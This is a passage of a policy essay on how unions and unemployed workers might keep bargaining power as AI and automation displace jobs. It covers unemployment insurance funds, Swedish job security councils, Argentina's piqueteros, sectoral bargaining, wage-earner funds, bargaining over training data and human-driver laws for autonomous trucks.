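
(The Swedish figure is higher than the Mediation Office's because it covers a narrower age group and leaves out full-time students with jobs.)

Norway, which nationalised its unemployment insurance in 1938, is the best comparison with Sweden. Almost 80% of public employees belong to a union in both countries. In the private sector, where layoffs are more common, union density was 64% in Sweden and 38% in Norway in 2022 and 2023, as we would expect if insurance leads people to join unions. The gap between Belgium and the Netherlands is harder to interpret, because Belgian unions also have a much stronger presence in workplaces.

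Unemployed members can't strike, but insuring them helps members who do, because people with a decent unemployment benefit are less likely to take a striker's job or offer to work for less than the union rate.

### Two tests of why people join

In January 2007, Sweden's centre-right government raised the monthly fee for fund membership from 90 to 105 kronor to about 330 to 365 kronor for most members. It also abolished the tax reductions for union dues and fund fees, which had given members back 40% of their fund fee. In the example above, a fee of 365 kronor would be worth paying only for someone with a yearly layoff risk above 7%, unless she valued the peace of mind.

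Kjellberg (2011) reports in *The Decline in Swedish Union Density since 2007* that union density in Sweden fell from 77% in 2006 to 71% in 2008. Unions lost 245,000 members, their steepest loss since a failed general strike in 1909. The losses were largest where fees rose most. Graduates' fees rose to only 240 kronor, and their unions lost 1% of their members in 2007, while the hotel and restaurant workers' fee rose to 361 kronor and their union lost 19%. Blue-collar unions had already been shrinking and graduates' unions growing, but both did worse than their earlier trends, the blue-collar unions by much more. Many people evidently saw the union and its unemployment fund as one purchase and left both when the price rose. Still, about seven in ten employees remained members, so cheap insurance can't have been the only reason to belong.

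In July 2008 the Swedish government tied each unemployment insurance fund's fee more closely to unemployment among its own members. The financial crisis followed within months, and during 2009 unemployment in the metalworkers' fund rose from 6% to 10.5% and its fee rose from 209 to 384 kronor. Union density among blue-collar manufacturing workers stayed at 81% that year and fell to 79% the next, although their jobs had become much less safe. White-collar workers in the same industry paid far lower fees, and their density rose. Under rules like these, insurance would cost most in occupations where machines were replacing workers. Sweden abandoned these fee differences in 2014, and when the pandemic hit, density rose by two points among both groups. Benefits had also become more generous by then, so the lower fees may not explain all of the increase.

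In 1992 Finnish employers helped to set up YTK, an independent fund that people could join without dealing with a union. It had 17,100 members at the end of its first year, 158,100 in 2000 and 539,400 in May 2026, more than a fifth of Finnish employees. In *Union Membership and the Erosion of the Ghent System*, Böckerman and Uusitalo (2005) used data on individuals from the 1990s to study why union density had fallen by more than ten percentage points in less than ten years. They attributed about a quarter of the fall to changes in the workforce and the labour market, and most of the rest to YTK.

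YTK's early members were mostly young, worked in private services and earned well above the average, according to Eurofound's *Independent unemployment insurance fund undermining unions*. They wanted insurance but had little use for the union that came with it. Böckerman and Uusitalo also found that people born after the early 1960s were less inclined to join unions, and some of them might have stayed out even without YTK. Since January 2026, Finns have been unable to deduct union dues from their taxes but can still deduct fund fees, which gives them another reason to buy only the insurance.

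People can join a union without adding to its bargaining power, as many do in Denmark. A 2002 law allowed unemployment insurance funds to recruit across occupations, which helped "yellow" unions to grow. These unions offer legal help and insurance but generally don't negotiate collective agreements, and their members usually keep working when other unions strike. One group of yellow unions charges 69 kroner a month, compared with 494 at 3F, the largest traditional union. According to FAOS's *Organisationsgrad på det danske arbejdsmarked 2008-2025* (2026), Danish union density rose slightly in 2025, to 68%, but more than half of the additional members were in yellow unions. Without those unions, density would be 53%.

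### Job security councils

Swedish unions also help laid-off people find work, through job security councils run jointly with employers. The first dates from the 1970s, when white-collar workers thought the public employment service did too little for them. Employers pay for the councils, typically with about 0.3% of their wage bill. The councils covered around 60% of the labour force in 2018, and workers don't have to be union members to get help.

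*Early counselling of displaced workers* (Andersson, 2018) describes how this works at TSL, the council for blue-collar workers in private companies. When a company plans layoffs, it and the union apply to TSL together and choose a firm of job coaches. Each worker gets a coach, who helps them work out which jobs they could do, write applications and prepare for interviews. More than 85% of the workers in the study started the coaching before their last day at the old job. In 2014, when an employee of the appliance maker Whirlpool in a Swedish industrial town heard about layoffs, colleagues told her within minutes that TRR, the white-collar council, would help (Government Executive, 2017).

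Placement rates would overstate the councils' effect, because many people would have found work anyway. To account for this, Andersson compared people who had just over the twelve months' employment needed to qualify with people who had just under it. All had lost their jobs in layoffs of five or more workers between 2006 and 2012. Coaching had no detectable effect on whether they became unemployed, how long they stayed unemployed or how much they earned over the next two years. But their next job lasted considerably longer with coaching, which suggests that the coaches helped them find a better match.

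Workers with about a year's service are the least likely to need such help. Someone who has spent 25 years at one machine may never have written a job application, and the study can't show whether coaching helps her. Many of the layoffs also happened during the financial crisis, when there were few vacancies for a coach to find.

*The Swedish job security councils*, a paper from TUAC, the body representing unions at the OECD, stresses that the councils build on Sweden's wide bargaining coverage and on rules against dismissal, which they don't replace. Notice periods let coaches start early, and wide coverage means many of a company's rivals pay the levy too. Small firms often escape the levy, since only 44% of employees in private companies with fewer than ten staff had a collective agreement in 2024, according to Kjellberg.

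### Councils of the unemployed in the United States

Where unions offered little to unemployed people, some of them organised outside the unions. In the United States, communist organisers began setting up Unemployed Councils in 1930, and by 1933 about a quarter of workers had no job. When bailiffs put a family's furniture on the pavement, a crowd carried it back in. Groups also sat in relief offices until officials gave a family food or money.

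A landlord may decide to wait for the rent if evicting one family means calling the police three times. In August 1931 Chicago police killed three men at an eviction protest, and the mayor temporarily suspended evictions. The following year the city withdrew a 50% cut in relief after a mass march.

Organised unemployed people could also help strikers. In 1934 a strike at the Auto-Lite car parts factory in Toledo, Ohio, was failing because the company had hired replacements. A local league of the unemployed, part of a rival movement to the councils, defied a court order, and its members joined the picket line in their thousands. The strikers won union recognition and a pay rise. The league's members had no work to withhold, but they could refuse to replace the strikers and stop others from doing so.

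Local concessions are easier to credit to the movement than the federal programmes that followed, because Franklin Roosevelt's government had many other reasons to create jobs and unemployment insurance. Those programmes weakened the movement. Its main organisations merged in 1936 into the Workers Alliance, which lobbied Congress and handled complaints from people on public works jobs. The sociologists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that the unemployed had won most through disruption, and lost influence when their leaders began building a formal organisation. This may partly explain the decline, but quarrels over communist influence also split the Alliance, and by the early 1940s war production had given most of its potential members jobs.

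### Argentina's road blocks

In June 1996, residents of Cutral Có and Plaza Huincul, two Argentine oil towns, blocked the roads for about a week. The privatised oil company had cut thousands of jobs there. The residents lifted the blockade when the provincial governor signed an agreement promising aid and work. Unemployed people elsewhere copied them and became known as *piqueteros*, or picketers. Roadblocks let them stop a factory's deliveries even though they had no jobs from which to strike.

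Governments responded with small monthly payments in return for community work, and often let the movements choose some of the recipients. Many groups gave places in these programmes to people who turned up at blockades. This solved a problem that all such movements have, which is that people who stay at home otherwise gain as much from a concession as those who face the police. In 2002, when unemployment passed 21%, a new programme for unemployed heads of household reached about two million people.

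Blockades became less common as the economy recovered after 2003 and some leaders took government posts. But millions of Argentines still worked without a formal job, as waste pickers, street vendors or members of small cooperatives. The movements began to organise these workers, and several movements founded a confederation in 2011, which became part of UTEP, a union of informal workers, in 2019. Because these workers had no employer, they bargained with the state. A law of December 2016 led to a "social wage" worth half the minimum wage, paid on top of their earnings.

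The Argentine movements outlasted the American ones partly because informal work never went away and partly because they had payments to administer. Administering payments also made them vulnerable. Javier Milei's government, which took office in December 2023, froze the payment at 78,000 pesos while prices rose by about 118% in 2024, so the payment lost more than half its value. The government also removed the movements as intermediaries and threatened to stop paying anyone who blocked a road.

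### When contributions no longer cover benefits

All insurance needs enough people who pay in and don't claim. If workers' contributions alone funded a benefit worth 60% of a wage, workers would have to pay about 3% of their wages at 5% unemployment and 15% at 20%. At 40% unemployment they would pay 40%, which would leave them with the same amount as the unemployed received. Well before unemployment got that high, few people would choose to join such a fund. Sweden's building workers' union had a smaller version of this problem during the financial crisis, when nearly half its members were out of work. Its extra income insurance cost about 200 million kronor, and the union abolished it in 2010.

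Job security councils would run short of money even sooner. In a company of 1,000 people who cost 500,000 kronor each a year, a 0.3% levy raises 1.5 million kronor a year. If 20 people lose their jobs, that provides 75,000 kronor for each. If 200 lose their jobs, the levy on the remaining 800 provides only 6,000 kronor for each, and coaches have fewer vacancies to send them to.

The Belgian arrangement could last longer, because unions there pay out money they don't have to raise from members. If a government taxed the profits of automated companies to fund benefits, unions could still deliver them, handle appeals and keep in touch with people who had left work for good. They could do this only as long as the government allowed it. Norway took over its unions' funds in 1938, and Sweden and Denmark each weakened theirs with a single change in the law.

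Movements of unemployed people need no contributions, and mass displacement would give them more potential members, with no economic recovery to draw those members back into jobs. They might also keep some power to disrupt. In the bargaining model, machines weaken strikers by keeping revenue coming in, but a blocked road stops an automated factory's deliveries just as it stops any other factory's. However, police can clear a road, and drivers stuck behind the blockade may well support the police. People who live on a government payment also risk losing it if they join in.

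## Proposals to bargain for whole industries, for ownership and for legal limits on automation

People who have already lost their jobs can do little more than block roads or lobby the government. Some proposals would therefore strengthen workers' position while they are still employed, by extending union agreements to whole industries or giving workers part ownership of companies. Others would legally bar companies from removing human workers from the job.

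### Rules that rivals escape

Suppose ten firms answer customer calls for retailers. Each charges $5 a call and makes a profit of 25 cents. A union asks one of them to promise that any caller who wants a person will get one, which would raise the average cost of a call by 40 cents. If the firm agrees and keeps its price at $5, it loses 15 cents a call. If it charges $5.40, its clients can move to the other nine. Its managers will probably refuse even if they like the idea, and its workers may not push very hard, because they need the firm to keep its clients.

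If the same rule binds all ten firms, they can all charge $5.40, and clients gain nothing by switching. Clients may still buy fewer calls. If the total falls by 5%, from ten million to 9.5 million, clients pay $3.8 million a year more for those calls than they would without the rule.

This matters most for expensive rules, such as minimum staffing. A firm acting alone can agree to a joint committee or six months' notice without having to raise its prices much.

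### American proposals for sectoral bargaining

In October 2026 the Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argued that high union density is sometimes not enough to protect workers from new technology, and that industry-wide bargaining can help. The center's modelling suggests that such bargaining could raise the number of American workers covered by collective bargaining from 16.5 million (about 11%) to 42.4 million (29%).

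The Center for American Progress' *4 things to know about sectoral bargaining* argues that sectoral bargaining would raise coverage because workers would keep their terms when one firm closed and another opened, and companies would gain less from contracting work out to avoid union wages. It cites an OECD finding that coverage is high and stable only in countries where sectoral bargaining is the main form of bargaining.

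That is good evidence that sectoral bargaining covers more people, but not that it produces rules on AI. Spain bargains largely by industry, so unions there could have raised new technology with whole industries, but they mostly had not. Only 6% of Spanish agreements in 2023 regulated its introduction.

The Economic Policy Institute published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* in November 2026 with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups. The paper builds on existing law, under which unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against displacement, and calls for Congress to strengthen bargaining through bills such as the PRO Act. That bill would penalise employers who punish organisers, let more contractors bargain as employees and stop companies from permanently replacing strikers. It passed the House of Representatives in 2020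 and 2021 but never the Senate. Employers still oppose it. Guthrie's *ATA to Congress* (2026) reported in December that the American Trucking Associations had urged Congress to reject it.

The institute's examples show what unions can win where they are already strong. The PRO Act would help workers form more unions, but the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* notes that it does not include sectoral bargaining. A newly unionised call centre would therefore still have nine rivals without a contract. An earlier paper, the Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, proposed that Congress consider sectoral bargaining or boards of worker, employer and government representatives.

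States can't easily fill the gap, because federal labour law overrides most state rules on bargaining in private companies. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, also from November 2026, proposes that Congress let states set their own rules for bargaining with several employers over AI and related technologies. This would be a much smaller change than a national system, and one state could try the idea before others adopted it. But a state's rules would not bind call centres in the next state, so the idea suits hospitals and hotels better than work that can move.

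### Flexibility, prices and slower adoption

An industry-wide wage can be too high for some places and lower than employers could afford in others. The economist Tito Boeri and colleagues compared Italy, where national agreements allow little local variation in pay, with Germany, where firms have more flexibility. They estimated in 2021 that employment in Italy would be about 11% higher under the German system, because employers in its poorer south could afford to hire more people.

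Germany's flexible bargaining system has not kept coverage high, though. Bellmann, Dustmann and Fitzenberger (2026) report that it has let firms adjust during downturns, but that union density and coverage have been declining for a long time. Some firms outside the agreements follow them voluntarily, which softens the decline. Low-paid workers are less likely to be covered, although they probably have the most to gain.

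Customers also pay for some of what workers win, as in the call-centre example. California offers a test of industry-wide pay. In April 2024 it set a minimum of $20 an hour for large fast-food chains, when its general minimum was $16. Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy, of the University of California, Berkeley, found no loss of jobs, but Jeffrey Clemens and colleagues later estimated that the state lost about 18,000 fast-food jobs. Reich and Sosinskiy also estimated that menu prices rose by about 3.7%, which looks modest for such a large rise in pay. A rule that kept people in work that software could do for almost nothing would cost customers far more.

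Such a rule could also delay useful technology, and companies might avoid it. A software firm that sells chatbots directly to retailers isn't a call centre, so an agreement for call centres would not cover it. AI makes this problem worse because it lets firms in one industry do work that used to be done in another.

Setting the same pay across an industry can speed up automation, because the least efficient firms can no longer survive by paying less and must buy better machines or close. Swedish unions wanted this in the 1950s and 1960s, and relied on the government to retrain the people who lost their jobs.

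### Board seats, works councils and wage boards

Marty Manley doubts that traditional unions can do much about AI, and his American Compass essay proposes several ways to supplement them. One is to put workers' representatives on company boards. Manley once served as a union representative on the board of a partly employee-owned steel company, and found that a colleague whom workers trusted could explain the firm's finances to them and discourage short-term strategies.

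Germany and most Scandinavian countries already give workers seats on company boards. Manley cites research finding that these seats do not raise pay or output, or affect layoffs, but do increase business investment. That should reassure shareholders more than it reassures workers who fear automation, since the extra investment may include machines that replace people. A minority on the board can learn about a plan early and argue against it, but can't stop it. A bill sponsored by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Tammy Baldwin would let employees elect 40% of the board at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, which would still leave them outvoted.

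Manley would also like American workplaces to have works councils. In Germany these councils helped workers keep their jobs when employers introduced robots, but they have legal rights that American councils might not get. American law forbids employers to fund worker organisations, a rule meant to prevent sham unions that managers control. In 2024 Marco Rubio and JD Vance, then senators, sponsored a bill to allow councils. Many unions have feared that such bodies would replace them. As a leader of the Machinists' union, Manley tried to sabotage workplace participation schemes by making a dozen unreasonable demands, until an aerospace executive agreed to all of them.

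A wage board solves the call centre's problem because it covers a whole industry, while board seats and councils operate inside one company. New York's Fast-Food Wage Board brought together representatives of workers, employers and the public to recommend a minimum wage for the industry. Manley thinks such boards could also influence how companies introduce AI, for instance by setting training standards. A wage board can cover workers who have no union, but the government decides its powers and may be reluctant to let it regulate software.

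Manley's essay also describes a way to reach competing employers without a new law. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a group of farmworkers, pressed fast-food and grocery chains to buy only from farms that follow a code of conduct. Farms that refuse lose customers, so those that agree are not at a disadvantage. Office workers could similarly press large clients of call centres or translation agencies, although shoppers may care less about how a company answers its phone than about whether farmworkers have water and shade.

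### Sweden's wage-earner funds

National pay bargaining in Sweden enriched the owners of the most profitable companies, which led unions to ask for ownership. LO, the blue-collar union federation, wanted equal pay for equal work whatever a company earned, so it held down pay in those companies. If an efficient firm could have paid 130 and the agreed rate was 100, its owners kept the other 30.

LO's economist Rudolf Meidner and two colleagues proposed a remedy, which LO's congress adopted in 1976. Each year, larger companies would issue new shares worth 20% of their profits to funds that represented all wage earners. The companies would pay out no cash, so they could still invest all their profits, but existing shareholders' stake would gradually shrink. No individual would own these shares, unlike the bonus shares that Samsung's workers received in 2026, and the funds could never sell them.

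Suppose a company makes a profit equal to 10% of its equity, the value of what its shareholders own. New shares worth a fifth of that profit equal 2% of equity. After *n* years, for every share that existed at the start there are 1.02ⁿ shares, so the funds own

1 − 1/1.02ⁿ

of the company. That is 18% after ten years, 33% after twenty and half after 35. The company's growth makes no difference as long as its rate of profit stays the same, but a more profitable company would change hands sooner.

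| Profit as a share of equity | New shares each year | Years until the funds own half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 70 |
| 10% | 2% | 35 |
| 15% | 3% | 23 |
| 20% | 4% | 18 |

A claim like this could outlast employers' need for labour, because owners receive profits whether people or machines do the work. In the bargaining model, once machines could maintain four-fifths of revenue during a strike, wages fell from 60 to 20 and the owners' share of the 100 in revenue rose from 40 to 80. If worker funds had owned half the company by then, they would have received 40 of that, bringing workers' total income back to 60 (ignoring the cost of the machines). If the company later needed no workers, the funds would still receive 50.

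This works only if the funds build up their holdings before companies automate. If AI displaced most of a company's workers within ten years, the funds would own 18% of it by then. Owning the employer also doesn't always capture the gains from automation. When a Swedish insurer replaces its clerks with software rented from an American company, part of the saving goes to the American company's shareholders.

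Business leaders objected that the plan would drive investment away. An investor who put 1,000 into a company that earned 10% would have 1,100 after a year, but if the company issued shares worth 20 to the funds, the investor would have 1,080. The return would fall from 10% to 8%, making a foreign project that offered 9% more attractive. A 20% tax on profits would reduce the investor's return by the same amount. Unlike a tax, Meidner's plan left the money in the company, but investors also knew that they would eventually lose control of the company.

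Control was probably the greater worry. Within a few decades, funds run by union representatives would have owned most of Sweden's large private companies. Supporters replied, correctly, that a few wealthy families already controlled much of Swedish industry. But the plan would have replaced one concentration of power with another, and unions would have represented both workers and owners in negotiations. If workers at one factory wanted to keep out a machine, the funds might want to install it to raise everyone else's dividends. A government could avoid some of these problems by giving the funds non-voting shares, which would still pay dividends but would give workers no say over which machines a company bought.

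The Social Democrats, LO's political allies, lost power in 1976 after 44 years in government, though nuclear power was also a major issue in that election. After returning to office, they passed a much weaker law, despite a march against the funds by about 75,000 people in Stockholm in October 1983. Rather than making companies issue shares, the law created five regional funds that bought shares on the stock exchange, using a tax on high profits and a small payroll levy. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, and payments into the funds stopped after 1990. They never owned more than a few per cent of the stock market. A centre-right government abolished them soon after it won the 1991 election, and much of their money went to research foundations.

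The experiment was too small and too short to show what Meidner's version would have done to investment or wages, but it does show how politically vulnerable the idea was. A fund that needs 35 years to acquire a majority stake has to last through eight or nine elections, and most voters would see little personal benefit by the first few.

### Bargaining over data

AI companies also depend on human work because they train their models on text, images and records that people produced. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to bargain over this material. These organisations would negotiate payment, limits on how developers use the material, and reports from developers on what they did with it.

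Their argument starts with prices in a competitive market, which tend towards the cost of supplying one more copy. For information, that cost is close to zero. Copyright, secrecy and the effort of finding what is useful in a large amount of text have helped producers earn a living anyway, but AI removes much of that effort. If producers can no longer earn enough, Vincent and colleagues expect fewer people to create new information and the few companies with the money to exploit it to become more powerful.

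Producers have little bargaining power individually because one producer's work seldom makes much difference to a model. Suppose the articles of 1,000 local newspapers together add $100 million to the value of an AI product, but leaving out any one newspaper would reduce that value by only $10,000 because the others contain much of the same information. If the newspapers negotiate separately, they can ask for at most $10,000 each, or $10 million in total. If they withhold all their articles together, they can bargain over up to $100 million.

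In the United States, however, they run the same legal risk as self-employed couriers who agree on a fee, because antitrust law exempts employees' unions but not groups of newspapers or freelance writers. Vincent and colleagues want competition authorities to say which joint negotiations they will allow, or to set conditions under which groups can bargain without fear of prosecution (a "safe harbour"). The European Commission did something similar for self-employed platform workers in 2022. Vincent and colleagues add that US states may also be able to protect such groups from federal antitrust law.

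Competition authorities would have reason to be careful, because a group that controlled most of the news could charge very high fees. Google could afford these more easily than a new company could, so a measure meant to spread power might strengthen the largest developers. Vincent and colleagues suggest that small developers could instead work closely with a few data organisations that suit their needs. That may work for a company building a legal or medical tool, but it may work less well for one that needs a broad range of text.

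The sums could also be too small to replace a wage. If AI companies paid $1 billion a year to 100 million users, each would get an average of $10. A few thousand specialists whose work is hard to find elsewhere could earn much more. Withholding data also gives people bargaining power only while developers need new material from them. Developers already have copies of much that people wrote in the past, and if they can train models on other data, producers who refuse to supply more will be like strikers whose employer can run without them.

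### Laws that require a human driver

A law can keep people in jobs without a union contract. The Teamsters, for example, want governments to require a human operator in self-driving vehicles. Such a rule would cover non-union drivers and every competing haulage company on the same roads, and it would still apply if a strike could no longer stop the trucks.

The Trucker reports that some states prohibit autonomous trucks, some allow them only with a human aboard, and others allow them with nobody inside. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026) found that Teamsters and AFL-CIO groups had stopped bills favourable to the driverless-vehicle industry in at least eight states by May 2026. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* lists Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington among the states where the Teamsters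 helped defeat such bills. Robots seem to have reduced unions' influence in Congress, but unions can still win in state legislatures, at least when they only have to stop a bill from passing.

Unions have found it harder to get new requirements into law. California's legislature passed a bill in 2023 to require human drivers in heavy autonomous trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He considered existing law sufficient, according to Insurance Journal's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Have Human Drivers Ride in Autonomous Trucks* (2023). He vetoed a similar bill in 2024 (California Air Resources Board). In August 2026 the California Teamsters sued over the state's new rules for self-driving trucks (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*).

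Estimates of the jobs at stake in California vary widely. The head of the state's labour federation told Fortune (2023) that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) gives the Teamsters' figure as about 400,000, while Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gives it as 200,000. The figures may cover different groups of drivers, and none is a forecast of how many jobs will disappear by a particular year.

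The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would replace state laws on autonomous vehicles and let manufacturers leave out steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel voted 12–11 for the bill in February 2026, and its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, instead wants a federal rule requiring a safety driver in robotaxis (self-driving taxis), according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*.

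A broader transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, won much more support, with a 62–2 vote in a House committee in May. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the bill's rules for trucks and buses, although its title wrongly implies that the vote was in the full House. The bill would require a human aboard only when a vehicle carried hazardous materials or mainly children, or when its software still needed a driver ready to take over. Manufacturers would have to show that their vehicles were at least as safe as human-driven ones. Anyone who supervised trucks remotely would need a commercial licence and have to work in the United States. A committee that included union representatives could recommend a limit on how many trucks one person supervised.

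These rules would keep some jobs in the country, but far fewer than a rule requiring one driver per truck would. The bill had still not become law in November, when Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, urged the new Congress to abandon it. The Democrat likely to lead the transport committee wanted to use it as a starting point, so the Teamsters may face much the same text in 2027.

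#### Safety and cost

The industry says driverless trucks can save lives and ease a shortage of drivers, while critics say they are dangerous and will eliminate jobs (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). *Congress’ belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, suggests that a national law on self-driving vehicles could save more than 30,000 American lives a year. That is most of the roughly 40,000 people who die on American roads each year, so the estimate assumes that nearly all vehicles become driverless and hardly ever crash. Crashes involving large trucks kill between 5,000 and 6,000 people a year, so driverless trucks alone could save at most that many.

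Pluribus News cites a count of 360 million miles driven by self-driving vehicles in the United States. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the country, so four or five deaths would be normal over that distance. That is too few to compare death rates with much confidence, although the mileage is enough to learn a good deal about minor crashes and injuries. Taxis on city streets also covered much of that distance, and they are easier to stop than a loaded truck on a motorway.

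A person in the cab could deal with a burst tyre, talk to the police or take over if the software failed. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs them, and a driver who has had nothing to do for five hours may react too late. The safety case for a human driver is therefore strong while the software often makes mistakes. As the software improves, that case weakens, while the case for protecting jobs grows stronger because more drivers can be replaced.

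If the law required a driver in every truck and counted time spent watching the software as driving, haulage companies would lose the savings in wages and the longer running hours that give them reason to buy a driverless system. Suppose a truck costs $2.25 a mile to run, including $1 for the driver, and remote supervision would cost 10 cents a mile. A 600-mile trip would cost $1,350 with a driver and $810 without. American drivers may drive for only 11 hours before they must rest, which at 55 miles an hour is about 600 miles. A driverless truck that ran for 20 hours could cover 1,100 miles.

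A human-driver law thus protects jobs more effectively than severance pay, but gives up nearly all the savings. Customers keep paying for the driver, and if driverless trucks are safer, some people will die in crashes that those trucks would have avoided. The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) accuses the union of obstruction and points to its history of adapting to technology. The comparison is not quite fair, because the trucks that replaced horse-drawn wagons still needed drivers, so Teamsters could switch to driving them. Driverless trucks offer most Teamsters no equivalent job.

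American railways show how such rules can end. For decades, unions kept firemen on diesel locomotives, which had no coal fire to tend, and some states required full crews by law. In 1963 Congress imposed arbitration to prevent a national strike, and the arbitrators let the railways eliminate most of these jobs in freight service. The rules had given many firemen another twenty years of work, but they became harder to defend as people saw that trains could run without firemen.

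*DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a compromise that Washington, DC, is considering. The bill, revised in November 2026, would allow robotaxis but limit each company to 200 vehicles and the city as a whole to 800. Drivers for apps such as Uber and contractors who maintain the robotaxis would gain the right to bargain collectively. The city could also set a minimum number of remote operators for a given number of vehicles.

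Operators would pay 7.5 cents a mile, half the fee in the original bill. For the first three years, after the city had covered its costs, a quarter of the revenue from permits and mileage would go towards retraining displaced drivers. If all 800 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, the mileage fees would raise $3 million, of which at most $750,000 would go to retraining. At $10,000 a person, that would retrain 75 drivers a year. Paid service is unlikely to begin before 2028 even if the council passes the bill quickly, so drivers would have time to organise first. The limit on vehicles would probably protect more of their jobs than the retraining money could replace, at least until a later council raised the limit.
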